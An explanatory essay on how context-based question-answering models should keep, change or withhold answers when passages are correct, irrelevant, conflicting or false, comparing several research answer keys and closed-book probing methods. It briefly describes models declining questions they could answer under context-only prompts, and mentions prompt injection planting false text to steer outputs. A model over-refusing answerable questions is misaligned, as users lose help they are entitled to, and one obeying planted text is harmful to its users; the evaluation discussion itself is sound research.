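# When a question-answering model should keep, change or withhold its answer: desired behaviours under noisy, conflicting or missing context, and how to test them

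## What context-based question answering is and where its answers come from

Context-based question answering is the task of answering a question with the help of a text supplied with it. The text can be one paragraph, a few web pages returned by a search engine, or a chapter of a company handbook. The system is now almost always a large language model, a neural network that learns to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Chat assistants that search the web work this way, and so do most tools that answer questions about a company's own documents.

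In context-based question answering, a model receives a question along with some text, called the context. A language model also learns many facts in training, so it can often answer without the context, and the two sources may give different answers. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) lists how an ideal system would behave with each kind of context. This section uses the question "Who is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?" to introduce the terms needed to follow that discussion.

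Until July 2026 the correct answer was Keir Starmer. He announced in June that he was stepping aside, as Schumacher reported in *UK* (2026), a Deutsche Welle news story. The British government's biography page, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026), gives 20 July 2026 as the day Burnham took over.

### Memory and context

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. For example, a model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest" (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026, *Memory vs. Context?*). It doesn't look the answer up; training has made that continuation likely. A model's closed-book answer is the answer it gives to a question without any context. If that answer is correct, the question is a known question for that model, and otherwise it is an unknown question. Which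 questions are known therefore differs from model to model.

Training data stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. The AI company Anthropic's documentation page *Models overview* lists June 2026 as the cutoff for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. That is before the handover in London, so without a search tool, such a model should answer "Keir Starmer", perhaps adding that a successor was on the way. The question is therefore "unknown" to the model, a slightly awkward label because the model does have an answer, though a wrong one.

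Context can fill gaps in a model's memory or correct errors in it, and developers sometimes write such context by hand. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a notice from Claude Opus 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic puts before each conversation. The notice describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026 and restored it in July. Those events happened after the training data ended, so the model's information about them comes "only from this notice".

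According to Willison, an earlier notice in the system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Without that notice, the model would deny that he was president, partly because of its training cutoff and partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Yet Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training data for the 4.6 models, about seven months after the inauguration. So a model does not reliably learn everything that happened before its cutoff. It probably learns less about the last months before the cutoff, since most of its training text is older.

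Nobody can write a notice for every fact that changes. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) produces the context automatically, in three steps:

1. Retrieve. A search component takes the user's question, ranks the documents in some collection (the web, a database, a folder of manuals) by how well they match it, and returns the best few.
2. Place the text in the prompt. A program joins the retrieved passages and the question into a single input. The format can be very plain: Shaier and colleagues use the word "question", the question itself, the word "context", and then the passage.
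3. Generate. The model reads this input and writes an answer, one word or fragment of a word at a time.

RAG does not change the model's weights. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, compare it with two other ways of keeping a model current. Knowledge editing alters the weights that bear on a particular fact, but it can leave the model inconsistent with itself. Continual training on new data takes a lot of computation, and the model may forget things it had learned before. RAG avoids these problems, but the old answer is still in the weights when the new one appears in the prompt, so Xu and colleagues regard conflicts between the two as inevitable.

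When the context conflicts with what a model has memorised, its answer depends on the probability it assigns to each possible continuation, given the prompt and its weights. Suppose a model with a June 2026 cutoff receives the question along with a passage about Burnham's appointment. In the notation of Fouilhé and colleagues, the quantities to compare are P(c_ctx | prompt), the probability of the answer in the context (Burnham), and P(c_mem | prompt), the probability of the memorised answer (Starmer). The output is just a name, with no indication of its source. If memory and context both support Burnham, a correct answer does not show whether the model used the passage. An evaluator who looks only at answers has to make the two sources differ to find out.

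### Questions about the world and questions about a passage

Shaier and colleagues separate two types of dataset. In one, the questions concern general knowledge, such as "Who is the current president?", and the context only supplements it. A model can attempt these questions without the context. In the other, the questions concern the context itself, such as what the narrator meant by some remark, so a model without the context can answer them only by chance.

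The Prime Minister question is about the world, whereas "Which of Burnham's earlier posts does the passage mention first?" is about a passage and can't be answered without it. A model has no remembered answer to the second kind of question, so only questions about the world can create a conflict between memory and context. Shaier and colleagues therefore restrict their experiments to datasets of questions about the world.

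The wording of a question can change its type. "According to this article, who is the Prime Minister?" is a question about what the article contains, so if the article wrongly names Gordon Brown, "Gordon Brown" is the correct answer. Without "According to this article", the same answer is wrong. In many real requests, it is unclear which type of question the user means.

The separation can also fail. Augenstein (2025) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that language models have often trained on the benchmarks researchers later use to test them. A model that saw a passage in training might answer a question about it even when the passage is missing.

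### Kinds of context

The table shows the kinds of context an evaluator needs, each with a short passage for the question "Who is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?", asked after 20 July 2026.

| Context | Example passage | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. | Burnham, which is true |
| Correct with a distractor | Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. Greater Manchester elected Burnham as its mayor in May 2017. | Burnham, which is true |
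| Irrelevant | The Prime Minister oversees the Civil Service and chooses the members of the government. | None |
| Empty | (no text) | None |
| Conflicting | Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. (For a model whose closed-book answer is Starmer.) | Burnham, against memory |
| Misleading | Gordon Brown became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. | Brown, which is false |
| Internally contradictory | Document 1: Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. Document 2: The Prime Minister is Keir Starmer. | Burnham and Starmer |

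A distractor is text that neither answers the question nor contradicts the answer. It can be a sensible sentence, like the one about Manchester, or a string of random words. A context is irrelevant when the whole passage neither contains nor implies an answer, even if it is on topic, as the passage about the Civil Service is. Shaier and colleagues use a cruder version in their tests, pairing each question with a random passage from elsewhere in the dataset.

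The correct passage and the conflicting passage in the table are deliberately the same sentence. Whether a passage is correct or misleading depends on the facts in the world, while whether it is conflicting depends on what a particular model has learned, so a passage can be both correct and conflicting. It can also be misleading without conflicting. An article from 2025 that calls Starmer the Prime Minister supports a wrong answer to a question asked in December 2026, but it agrees with the memory of a model whose training ended in June. A passage that conflicts with one model's memory may match another's, which is why Xu and colleagues warn that a test set for such conflicts has to fit the model under test.

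Published work does not always distinguish these meanings. To test conflicting knowledge, Shaier and colleagues use "alternative" contexts, which are ordinary passages in which a program has replaced the correct answer with another one. A typical passage of this kind is therefore false as well as conflicting, like the sentence about Gordon Brown and unlike the news of Burnham's appointment.

Separately from the distinctions in the table, a context is sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question, whether or not that information is true. The Brown passage is sufficient, but the Civil Service passage is not.

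### Where the disagreements lie

Xu and colleagues sort knowledge conflicts into three types, according to which sources disagree.

A context-memory conflict occurs when the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, as when a passage names Burnham and the closed-book answer is Starmer. Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts mainly to changes in the world since training and to misinformation in the context, whether accidental or planted. Which cause is more likely depends partly on the kind of fact. Augenstein distinguishes static facts, which have one possible value, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which vary with the viewpoint. The holder of an office is a temporal fact, so a recent passage that contradicts memory may well be an update. But the year of the Battle of Hastings cannot have changed, so if a passage contradicts memory about it, either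 the passage or the memory is wrong.

In an inter-document conflict, which Xu and colleagues call inter-context conflict, documents within one context support different answers. A single document can also contradict itself. Documents may disagree because one is out of date, because one is false, or because their writers see a disputed matter differently. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists these three types and adds conflicts of inference, granularity and ambiguity. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *(D)RAGged Into a Conflict* that different causes call for different responses. For example, a date on each document would resolve the conflict in the table, but not a disagreement over who was the best Prime Minister since the war.

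An intra-memory conflict lies within a model's weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes it as a model giving different responses to similar inputs, mainly because its training data contained conflicting information. For example, Burnham is the seventh British Prime Minister in ten years, so a recent model's training text contains articles that present each of his six predecessors as the current one. The model might answer "Who is the Prime Minister?" with one name and "Who leads the British government?" with another. Researchers look for such conflicts by rewording a question and comparing the answers, a method that *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, also describes. These conflicts make evaluation harder, because a model whose answer depends on the phrasing has no single closed-book answer to use for comparison.

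### Keeping, changing and withholding an answer

The baseline is the model's closed-book answer, which it gives without any context. When a context is added, the model keeps its answer if the new one matches the baseline and changes it if the new one differs. It withholds an answer, or abstains, if it declines to answer and states that the available information does not settle the question. These terms describe only behaviour, so a model can keep a wrong answer or change to one.

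A model should keep its answer when the new text gives no reason to change it. If it correctly answers "Burnham", it should still do so after reading about the Civil Service. A false passage about Gordon Brown is a harder case, but a user who wants the truth is better off if the model keeps "Burnham" there too. The model should not keep an answer from memory that is out of date. Continuing to answer "Starmer" with the government's own announcement in the prompt defeats the purpose of retrieval.

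Changing an answer can likewise be right or wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the football World Cup. "Argentina are the world champions" was true from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model should usually trust a prompt that reports the result over its own memory. They add that models need to withstand false information in prompt injections, text that an attacker plants in the material a model reads in order to steer its output. The two cases can be hard for a model to tell apart, since in both a sentence in the prompt contradicts what is stored in the model's weights. Much research has passed over this difficulty by testing models on question answering from a passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze observe in *Task Matters* that this setting assumes a task should always rely on the passage provided.

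Withholding an answer is right when neither source can support one, for instance when a model has learned nothing about some minor office and the retrieved page does not name the office's holder. It may also be right when two documents disagree and nothing in either shows which to believe. Declining a question the system could have answered is over-abstention. The word "unanswerable", common in this literature, can mislead here because a benchmark may apply it to any question whose answer is missing from the passage. Shaier and colleagues object that a model may still have the answer in its weights, and they reserve "truly unanswerable" for questions that no system could settle whatever it had learned, such as philosophical or subjective ones. With only the Civil Service passage in view, the Prime Minister question is unanswerable in the benchmark's sense, but a model trained on news from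 August 2026 could still answer it correctly.

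## Specifying the correct response for each kind of context

An evaluator has to decide what the correct response is before marking a model's response right or wrong. That decision is easy when the passage is correct, but researchers have published contradictory answer keys for passages that are false or lack the answer.

To compare the keys, suppose we ask two models in December 2026, "Who is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?" The question is known for the up-to-date model, because it answers "Burnham" closed-book, and unknown for the out-of-date model, because it answers "Starmer".

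### The seven desiderata

Shaier and colleagues drew up their list by asking how an ideal question-answering model would behave with different types of context. Three of the seven items apply to every question:

- (a) With the original context, answer correctly.
- (b) With the original context plus a distractor, answer correctly.
- (c) With a conflicting context, change the answer to the one in the context.

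Two apply only to known questions:

- (d) With no context, answer correctly.
- (e) With an irrelevant context, answer correctly.

And two apply only to unknown questions:

- (f) With no context, answer incorrectly or reply "unanswerable".
- (g) With an irrelevant context, give the same answer as with no context.

Shaier and colleagues also present the list in a six-row table. Their "alternative" contexts are edited passages that support a different answer.

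| Row | Context | Distractor | Known question | Unknown question | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | No | True answer | True answer | a |
| 2 | Original | Yes | True answer | True answer | b |
| 3 | Alternative | No | The context's answer | The context's answer | c |
| 4 | Alternative | Yes | The context's answer | The context's answer | c |
| 5 | None | No | True answer | Wrong answer or "unanswerable" | d, f |
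| 6 | Irrelevant | No | True answer | Wrong answer or "unanswerable" | e, g |

Row 1 is the ordinary reading test. Row 2 is there because users and search systems supply varying amounts of text that is irrelevant to the question, and a usable system has to cope with it.

In row 3, a relevant context should always override what the model learned in training, because the world keeps changing. Row 4 adds a distractor to the same demand. But the argument for row 3 concerns true updates, such as the out-of-date model reading about Burnham's appointment, while the passages used to test it are mostly false, like one in which Gordon Brown is the Prime Minister. Using false passages is reasonable in practice, because an evaluator needs thousands of passages that contradict a model's memory, and true updates that the model hasn't learned are hard to collect in bulk. A false passage can also show whether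 the model is using the text. The answer "Brown" is then evidence that the model used the passage, but nobody who asked the question would want that answer.

Row 5 follows from the definitions of known and unknown questions, so a model cannot fail item d or item f. The row sorts the questions for the other tests. Shaier and colleagues add that an ideal system would know as much as possible and so have few unknown questions.

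Shaier and colleagues agree that an ideal model would reply "unanswerable" when it cannot answer. They also accept a wrong answer in that case because most existing datasets contain no questions that are unanswerable for every system, and because some models have to choose from a fixed set of answers that does not include "unanswerable".

Row 6 is straightforward for known questions, because an irrelevant passage gives the model no reason to abandon a correct answer. It looks odd for unknown questions. The out-of-date model answers "Starmer" without context, and if it receives a passage about the Civil Service, the desired response is still "Starmer", which is wrong.

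This keeps the model consistent, since a passage with no bearing on the question should not change its answer. Switching to "Boris Johnson" after reading about the Civil Service would violate item g. Switching to the correct answer, "Burnham", would also violate it, because item g concerns whether the passage changed the answer, not whether the answer is true. The table is looser than the wording here, since its cell accepts any wrong answer, including "Boris Johnson". To test item g properly, an evaluator has to store each closed-book answer and compare the new answer with it.

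Item g also doesn't allow for irrelevant passages that contain useful evidence. Suppose the passage reads "The new Prime Minister, who took office in July 2026, oversees the Civil Service." It names nobody, so it does not answer the question. But it is good evidence that the out-of-date model's answer, "Starmer", may be wrong. A careful system would withdraw the name, which item g counts as a fault. This problem will seldom arise with the random passages that Shaier and colleagues pair with questions, but it will arise more often with a search engine, because the passages it returns are on the topic.

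### The order of priority behind the list

The demands in the table follow an order of priority that Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, had set out two years earlier:

relevant context > parametric knowledge > irrelevant context

Here ">" means "takes priority over". Li and colleagues wanted to correct a model without retraining it, by keeping a long list of corrections in plain language and putting the relevant ones into the prompt. For this to work, the model must follow a relevant passage even when it contradicts what the model remembers, which they call controllability. The model must also ignore irrelevant passages, which they call robustness, because a search system will sometimes fetch the wrong text.

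They turned the order into two training equations:

M′(c + q) = a, when r = 1

M′(c + q) = M(q), when r = 0

The question is q, the context is c, and the plus sign joins them into one input. M is the model before this training and M′ is the model after it. The label r is 1 if the context is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The answer a is the answer the context supports, so for an edited passage it is the false answer.

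The first equation produces rows 1 to 4 of the table and the second produces row 6. In the second, the target is M(q), the model's closed-book answer, whether or not that answer is true. For the out-of-date model, M(q) is "Starmer", so the equation already implies the odd requirement in item g. Li and colleagues chose this target because when they trained models to give the true answer next to an irrelevant passage, the models became more likely to ignore relevant passages too.

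Li and colleagues count a context as relevant only if it logically entails an answer. One of their examples pairs a question about how British art has survived in Normandy with a passage on how Norman art survived in Britain. The passage is on a similar subject but doesn't answer the question, so the model should answer from memory. The model isn't given the label r and has to infer relevance from the text. Li and colleagues therefore train it to attach a note to each answer, such as "(from context)" or "(irrelevant context)", so that an evaluator can see whether it treated the passage as relevant.

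A relevant passage may be unreliable. In another of their examples, an edited biography of Roger Waters places him and David Gilmour in the Rolling Stones instead of Pink Floyd. The passage entails an answer, so r = 1 and the target is "The Rolling Stones". Li and colleagues recognise that some contexts deserve less trust, and as future work they suggest a longer order that ranks some sources above the model's own knowledge and others below it. A government website might then override memory, while an anonymous forum post would not. This would require ranking the sources first, which their experiments do not attempt.

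### Different answer keys for the same passage

Give the up-to-date model the sentence "Gordon Brown became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026." What should it answer?

Under a context-first key, the correct answer is "Brown". Several research groups score edited passages this way. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built 99,094 examples by replacing the names that answer a question with other names of the same type, and they treat an answer from memory as unfaithful. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, have a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a false claim, such as "wood is magnetic", and they score that claim as the correct choice.

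Under a truth-first key, the correct answer is "Burnham". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, use the term "situated faithfulness" for giving the correct answer whether the context is correct or not. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) has a similar key for documents with planted errors. The model should say that the documents contain factual errors and then give the correct answer.

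Other researchers expect the model to abstain. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) takes a passage that answers a question about who sang a song and changes the singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. Any answer counts as a failure, even "Tami Lynn", because Setiawan is testing whether the model detects an unreliable context, and a correct answer might be luck. So if the up-to-date model answers "Burnham" when given the Brown passage, it passes under Huang and colleagues' key but fails under Shaier and colleagues' and Setiawan's.

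The keys also differ on irrelevant passages. Under item e, the up-to-date model should still answer "Burnham" when it reads about the Civil Service. Under a context-only key it should abstain, since the passage doesn't support any name. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) test each question twice, once with a passage that supports the answer and once with a slightly altered version that lacks the essential information. They count a correct answer in the second case as an error, which they call "internal knowledge leakage". Ming and colleagues likewise expect "unknown" whenever the context doesn't answer the question.

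Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, reject that key. They hold that a system should abstain only when neither the documents nor the model's memory can support an answer. For the Civil Service passage, the up-to-date model should therefore answer "Burnham" and the out-of-date one should say it doesn't know. This rule matches that of Shaier and colleagues when the model knows the answer, but is stricter when it doesn't, because "Starmer" no longer counts as an acceptable response.

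Chen and colleagues combine two rules in one benchmark: truth-first for documents with errors and context-only for documents without the answer. Applying both to the up-to-date model would be strange, because it would have to supply "Burnham" from memory when given a false document about Brown but withhold the same name when given the Civil Service document. They avoid this conflict by testing missing answers with news that was recent in 2023, which the models had probably not learned, and planted errors with facts that a model already knew. However, a model trained since then has probably learned the answers to some of the news questions, such as who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. An evaluator who reuses those questions today would mark correct remembered answers as failures.

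*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposes a fourth rule, that the model should report the conflict and give one answer per source. The matrix shows all four rules applied to the Prime Minister question.

| Passage | Closed-book answer | Context-first | Truth-first | Context-only | Report both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (Burnham), with or without a distractor | Burnham | Burnham | Burnham | Burnham | Burnham |
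| Correct (Burnham), with or without a distractor | Starmer | Burnham | Burnham | Burnham | Burnham from the passage, Starmer from memory |
| Misleading (Brown) | Burnham | Brown | Burnham | Brown, or abstain if the key also requires a true passage | Brown from the passage, Burnham from memory |
| Misleading (Brown) | Starmer | Brown | Burnham, which is out of reach | Brown, or abstain if the key also requires a true passage | Brown from the passage, Starmer from memory |
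| Irrelevant or empty | Burnham | Burnham | Burnham | Abstain | No conflict to report |
| Irrelevant or empty | Starmer | Starmer | Burnham, which is out of reach | Abstain | No conflict to report |
| Two documents, one for Burnham and one for Starmer | Either | Undefined | Burnham | Report that the documents conflict | Both names, each with its document |

"Out of reach" means the true answer is in neither the passage nor the model's memory. The context-first cell in the last row is undefined because the order of priority ranks context against memory but doesn't rank one relevant document over another.

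### The case for each rule

A context-first policy suits facts that change and documents that the model has never seen. If the out-of-date model reads the government's announcement about Burnham, the user wants the new name. If an employee asks how much notice to give before leaving, the model may have learned what other companies require, but only the employee's own contract or handbook can show what applies to them.

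The rule's weakness is that whoever wrote the passage controls the answer. A company wants this for its own handbook, but it is dangerous for an open web search. Anyone can publish a page that names Gordon Brown, and Li and colleagues' equations would train the model to repeat it.

Truth-first is the natural rule for the open web. Huang and colleagues list reasons a context can be wrong, including online misinformation, deliberate deception, careless human input and old data. They also collected Reddit posts with real factual mistakes and paired each with a question that the post answers wrongly. Human annotators checked the true answers against authoritative sources. A user who asks such a question wants the true answer rather than the post's claim.

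But truth-first sets a goal without giving a method for reaching it. It requires the out-of-date model to change its answer when it reads about Burnham and the up-to-date model to keep its answer when it reads about Brown, though the two cases can be hard for a model to tell apart. The rule is therefore of little use unless the system has some way to judge which source is more likely to be right.

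Truth-first also limits the score a model can reach, and Huang and colleagues calculate that limit. They test each question once with a correct context and once with an incorrect one. With correct contexts, a model can reach 100%. With incorrect contexts, it can do no better than its closed-book accuracy, p, because a false passage cannot help it with a question it couldn't answer before. The overall score is the average of the two, so its maximum is (1 + p)/2. A model with a closed-book accuracy of 60% can score at most 80%, even if it makes no avoidable mistakes. Comparing two models on this score alone would partly measure how much each one knows.

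The formula gives no credit for abstaining either. If the out-of-date model reads the Brown passage and replies that it isn't sure, it scores zero, the same as if it had answered "Brown". I expect most users would prefer an admission of uncertainty to that answer, so an evaluator who adopts truth-first should probably add Thakur and colleagues' rule for questions that neither source can answer.

Answering only from the context is most justified when someone must trace every statement to a document. Ming and colleagues say that ungrounded answers can do serious harm in healthcare, finance and law. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning in large models, uses their test for this reason, and relates it to a lawyer's need for a system that abstains when the case materials are incomplete. Suppose a lawyer asks for the time limit on a contract claim and the file does not give it. The model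 may supply a limit from its training data that applies in another country or comes from a law that has since changed. Even if the limit is correct, the lawyer has no document to cite for it.

For many questions about private files, a context-only rule has no drawback. A model has no stored information about a particular patient's allergies, so if the record does not list them, it should abstain under Thakur and colleagues' rule too. The drawback appears with general questions. When Thakur and colleagues tried a context-only prompt on their own benchmark, models declined many questions they could have answered. The prompt came from *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models refuse when a context is defective.

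The context-only rule also does not protect anyone from a false document. The Brown passage supports "Brown", so a model that follows the rule will answer "Brown", though a reader can at least trace the mistake to the passage. Setiawan's stricter key removes the mistake, but it requires the model to check the passage against outside information, which a model restricted to the context cannot use.

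An answer key that includes abstention also has to define it. Ming and colleagues accept "unknown" or, under a looser scoring, a phrase with a similar meaning. Muhamed and colleagues count a refusal as correct only if it gives the right one of six codes, which cover defects such as missing information, a contradiction or a false premise. Thakur and colleagues distinguish admitting ignorance from denying that something exists. They asked about copper horse armour, an item that the documentation for the game *Minecraft* covered only after their documents ended, and one model replied that no such item existed. The model had no grounds for saying so, and they count the reply as a failure. Similarly, if somebody asks the out-of-date model what Prime Minister Burnham announced in August, it should say that it doesn't know rather than insist that Burnham isn't the Prime Minister.

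### Reporting both answers

Wang and colleagues argue that the user, not the model, should choose between conflicting sources, because an informed decision requires seeing both answers. They therefore want the model to detect the conflict, identify the part of the text where it occurs, and give a separate answer from each source.

To test these goals, they asked a model to describe each of 9,083 people, places and ideas in 50 words without any context. They then altered each description, for instance by replacing a date or a name. For the third goal, they gave the model the altered text and a question about the altered part, and asked it to answer once from the text and once from what it already knew. The answer key contained the answer in the altered text and the model's own closed-book answer.

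Wang and colleagues mainly tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the plain prompt, it gave both answers correctly in only 3.1% of cases, and it usually failed because it returned a single answer. They then wrote instructions that separated the sources with words such as "solely" and "disregard" and had the model repeat the question between its two answers. This raised the figure to 56.9%. When they simply asked the model whether a text conflicted with its stored knowledge, it identified only 14.4% of the altered texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo is far behind current models, so these figures are a poor guide to how a system would perform today.

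One clear advantage of the proposal over the other rules is that the evaluator does not need to know which source is right. It also presents both answers when the model cannot tell an update from a falsehood. For example, the out-of-date model could usefully reply, "The article names Andy Burnham; I had learned that it was Keir Starmer", because the user can then see why the two answers differ.

Reporting both answers works less well when neither is true. If the out-of-date model reads the Brown passage and reports both "Brown" and "Starmer", it gets full marks under this key, because the answer from memory only has to match the model's closed-book answer. The user gets two wrong names and no hint that the correct answer is a third. Users often ask because they can't judge the answer themselves, so two candidates may not help them much. For every fact that has changed since training, a system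 that reports both will add an obsolete answer to a correct one. I think the proposal is best kept for conflicts that the system has tried and failed to resolve.

### Writing the rule into the instructions and the answer key

None of these rules is correct for every request, and researchers have begun to build tests that reflect this. Sun and colleagues use the same conflict in different tasks, and the correct answer depends on the task. It is the passage's answer when the model is asked to answer from the passage, and the remembered answer when the model is asked to answer from memory and treat the passage as a distraction. Another task asks for both answers.

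In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) similarly vary the instructions while keeping the question and context the same. In one mode, the model must answer strictly from the context. In the other, the instructions warn that the context may be misleading and ask for the factually correct answer. The answer key changes with the mode, so for the Brown passage, "Brown" would be correct in the first and "Burnham" in the second. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that a brief instruction to use only the document or to use the model's own knowledge was enough to change which source models followed.

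Without such an instruction, a failure is hard to interpret. Shaier and colleagues give the model only the question and the context, each with a label, and don't specify which behaviour they want. If the up-to-date model is given the Brown passage and answers "Burnham", it fails item c, but it may have overlooked the passage or read it and sensibly rejected it.

The instruction can also contradict the answer key. Setiawan's prompts tell the model to answer using only the provided context, and one adds that it should abstain if the context does not contain enough information. The edited song passage contains enough information to give an answer, but that answer is wrong, so a model that follows the prompt exactly will answer "Anne Archer" and be marked wrong. Setiawan acknowledges that such prompts tell the model to check whether a context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. A fair test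 of the stricter key would tell the model to abstain if it has reason to think the passage is false.

The practical step is therefore to fill in a column of the matrix before building any test contexts, and to write instructions that would lead a careful human reader to the same answers. For a law firm's document assistant, the instructions might read: "Answer only from the documents in the file. If they do not contain the answer, say so. If they disagree, give each answer and name the document it comes from." Under these instructions, the correct response to the Civil Service passage is to abstain, even if the model learned about Burnham in training, and the correct response to two conflicting documents is to give both names with their sources.

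Under those instructions, the assistant will still repeat an error if one document in the file is false and nothing else in the file contradicts it. The firm may accept this because its lawyers check the documents themselves, or it may want the assistant to add a warning when a document contradicts what the model has learned. The evaluator needs the firm's decision before editing any passages, because it determines whether the response "Brown" without a warning should pass.

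## Finding out what the model already knows

Under some answer keys, the correct response to a passage depends on the model's closed-book answer, so an evaluator has to collect its closed-book answers before scoring the other tests.

The closed-book answer matters even under a context-only key, where the correct response is the same for every model. If a model never learned who the Prime Minister is, abstaining on the Civil Service passage is no evidence that it follows the context-only rule, because it had no answer to withhold.

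Fouilhé and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave 31 models prompts that contradict a well-known fact. The smaller models almost never gave the true author of a book, so they seemed to be following the prompt closely. But the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights also named the right author 0% of the time without the contradiction, so they had followed the context because they didn't know the right answer.

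### The closed-book probe

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Ask every question without context, with any search tool switched off, in the wording and format planned for the later tests.
2. Store each answer and score it against the correct one.
3. For each model separately, put the questions it answered correctly in the known set and the rest in the unknown set.
4. Run the later tests on both sets, and compare each new answer with the stored one.

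The wording in step 1 matters. Fouilhé and colleagues found that how often a model preferred its memorised answer to a contradictory prompt could change by as much as 95 percentage points when the question was rephrased, for instance as a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of". If the probe and the test use different wording, the model may change its answer because of the wording rather than the context.

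The number of questions a model already knows can differ greatly between models. Jeripity Venkata put the same 450 questions to five models, and GPT-5.5 answered 279 correctly while DeepSeek V3 answered 178. This makes the models hard to compare. If each model is tested on the questions it knows, the questions differ between models, and the more knowledgeable model probably gets more obscure facts. If all of them are tested only on the questions that every model knows, the test consists mostly of easy facts. Reporting both results takes little extra work, since the answers have already been collected.

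### Lucky guesses and missed answers

A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing. Shaier and colleagues acknowledge that guesses may have enlarged their known sets, and a simple correction shows by how much.

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest. It will get a quarter of the rest right, so:

observed share = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

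k = (observed share − 0.25) / 0.75

Shaier and colleagues tested BERT, a small language model from 2018, on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Without context, it answered 52.7% correctly. The formula puts the share it actually knew at (0.527 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 37%. The other 16 points are lucky guesses, which make up 30% of the questions counted as "known".

The problem is much worse on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. ALBERT, a model related to BERT, scored 22.7%, which is below chance, so there is no sign that it knew anything. Its known set is the questions it guessed correctly. The later results fit this. Given the original passages, ALBERT scored 76.6% on its known questions and 77.9% on its unknown ones, whereas nearly all the other models did better on the known set. Even the best closed-book score on MedMCQA, Longformer's 32.3%, falls to just under 10% after correcting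 for guessing, so about 70% of its known questions are guesses too. Differences between known and unknown questions on this dataset therefore mean little for any of the models.

The formula assumes that guesses are spread evenly over the options. A model that can rule out two of the four will guess right half the time, and then the true share is lower than the formula gives. The formula also estimates how many answers are guesses, but not which ones. To filter out guesses, an evaluator can ask each question several times with the options in a different order and keep only the questions that the model gets right every time. A random guesser will get a question right three times in a row only one time in 64. A model that always picks the most technical-sounding option will still pass whenever that option is correct, so it's safer to drop the options and have the model write the answer.

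Written answers bring the opposite error, where a question the model can answer ends up in the unknown set. A program that requires an exact match will reject "Andrew Burnham" when the answer key has "Andy Burnham". Strict matching gave GPT-3.5 a closed-book score of 0.3% on one dataset, although human readers judged that 28 of 100 of its responses answered the question. Looser matching can also miss correct answers. Jeripity Venkata's program matches only words of at least six letters, so it can miss short surnames such as "Brown".

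A second check on the rejected answers catches most of these cases. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) use exact matching first, then a language model to check whether each rejected answer means the same as the correct one. The combined method agreed with human judgement on all 200 answers they checked. It requires one extra model call per rejected answer.

Some questions have no unique answer without their passage. Shaier and colleagues had two annotators read 100 questions from SQuAD, a popular dataset built on Wikipedia passages, and 31 had this problem. An evaluator should remove such questions before the probe, because they would count as unknown for every model, however much it had learned.

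### Asking more than once

The probe that takes the least compute asks the model each question once and records its greedy answer, which the model produces by picking the most probable next word at every step. This probe can't distinguish an answer the model always gives from one that depends on how the question is phrased.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ask each question several times instead. They vary the worked examples that come before the question, and they also draw random samples from the model's possible answers. This gives four categories:

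- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer is always correct.
- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer is sometimes correct.
- WeaklyKnown: the greedy answer is never correct, but a random sample sometimes is.
- Unknown: no answer is correct.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses only HighlyKnown facts to measure what a model forgets during further training. The same restriction makes sense for testing whether a model keeps its answer when it reads a passage. A MaybeKnown answer might have changed even without the passage, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the change to it.

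Repeated sampling takes more compute, ten times as much for ten samples, and it won't reveal an error that the model makes every time. The out-of-date model may answer "Starmer" in all ten samples, which would be consistent but wrong, so an evaluator should record both how many answers are correct and how many agree with each other.

An evaluator can also prompt the model to state its confidence in each answer. This takes only a few extra words per question, but the stated confidence is generated text and may not track accuracy. To check, the evaluator can group the answers by stated confidence and calculate what fraction of each group is correct.

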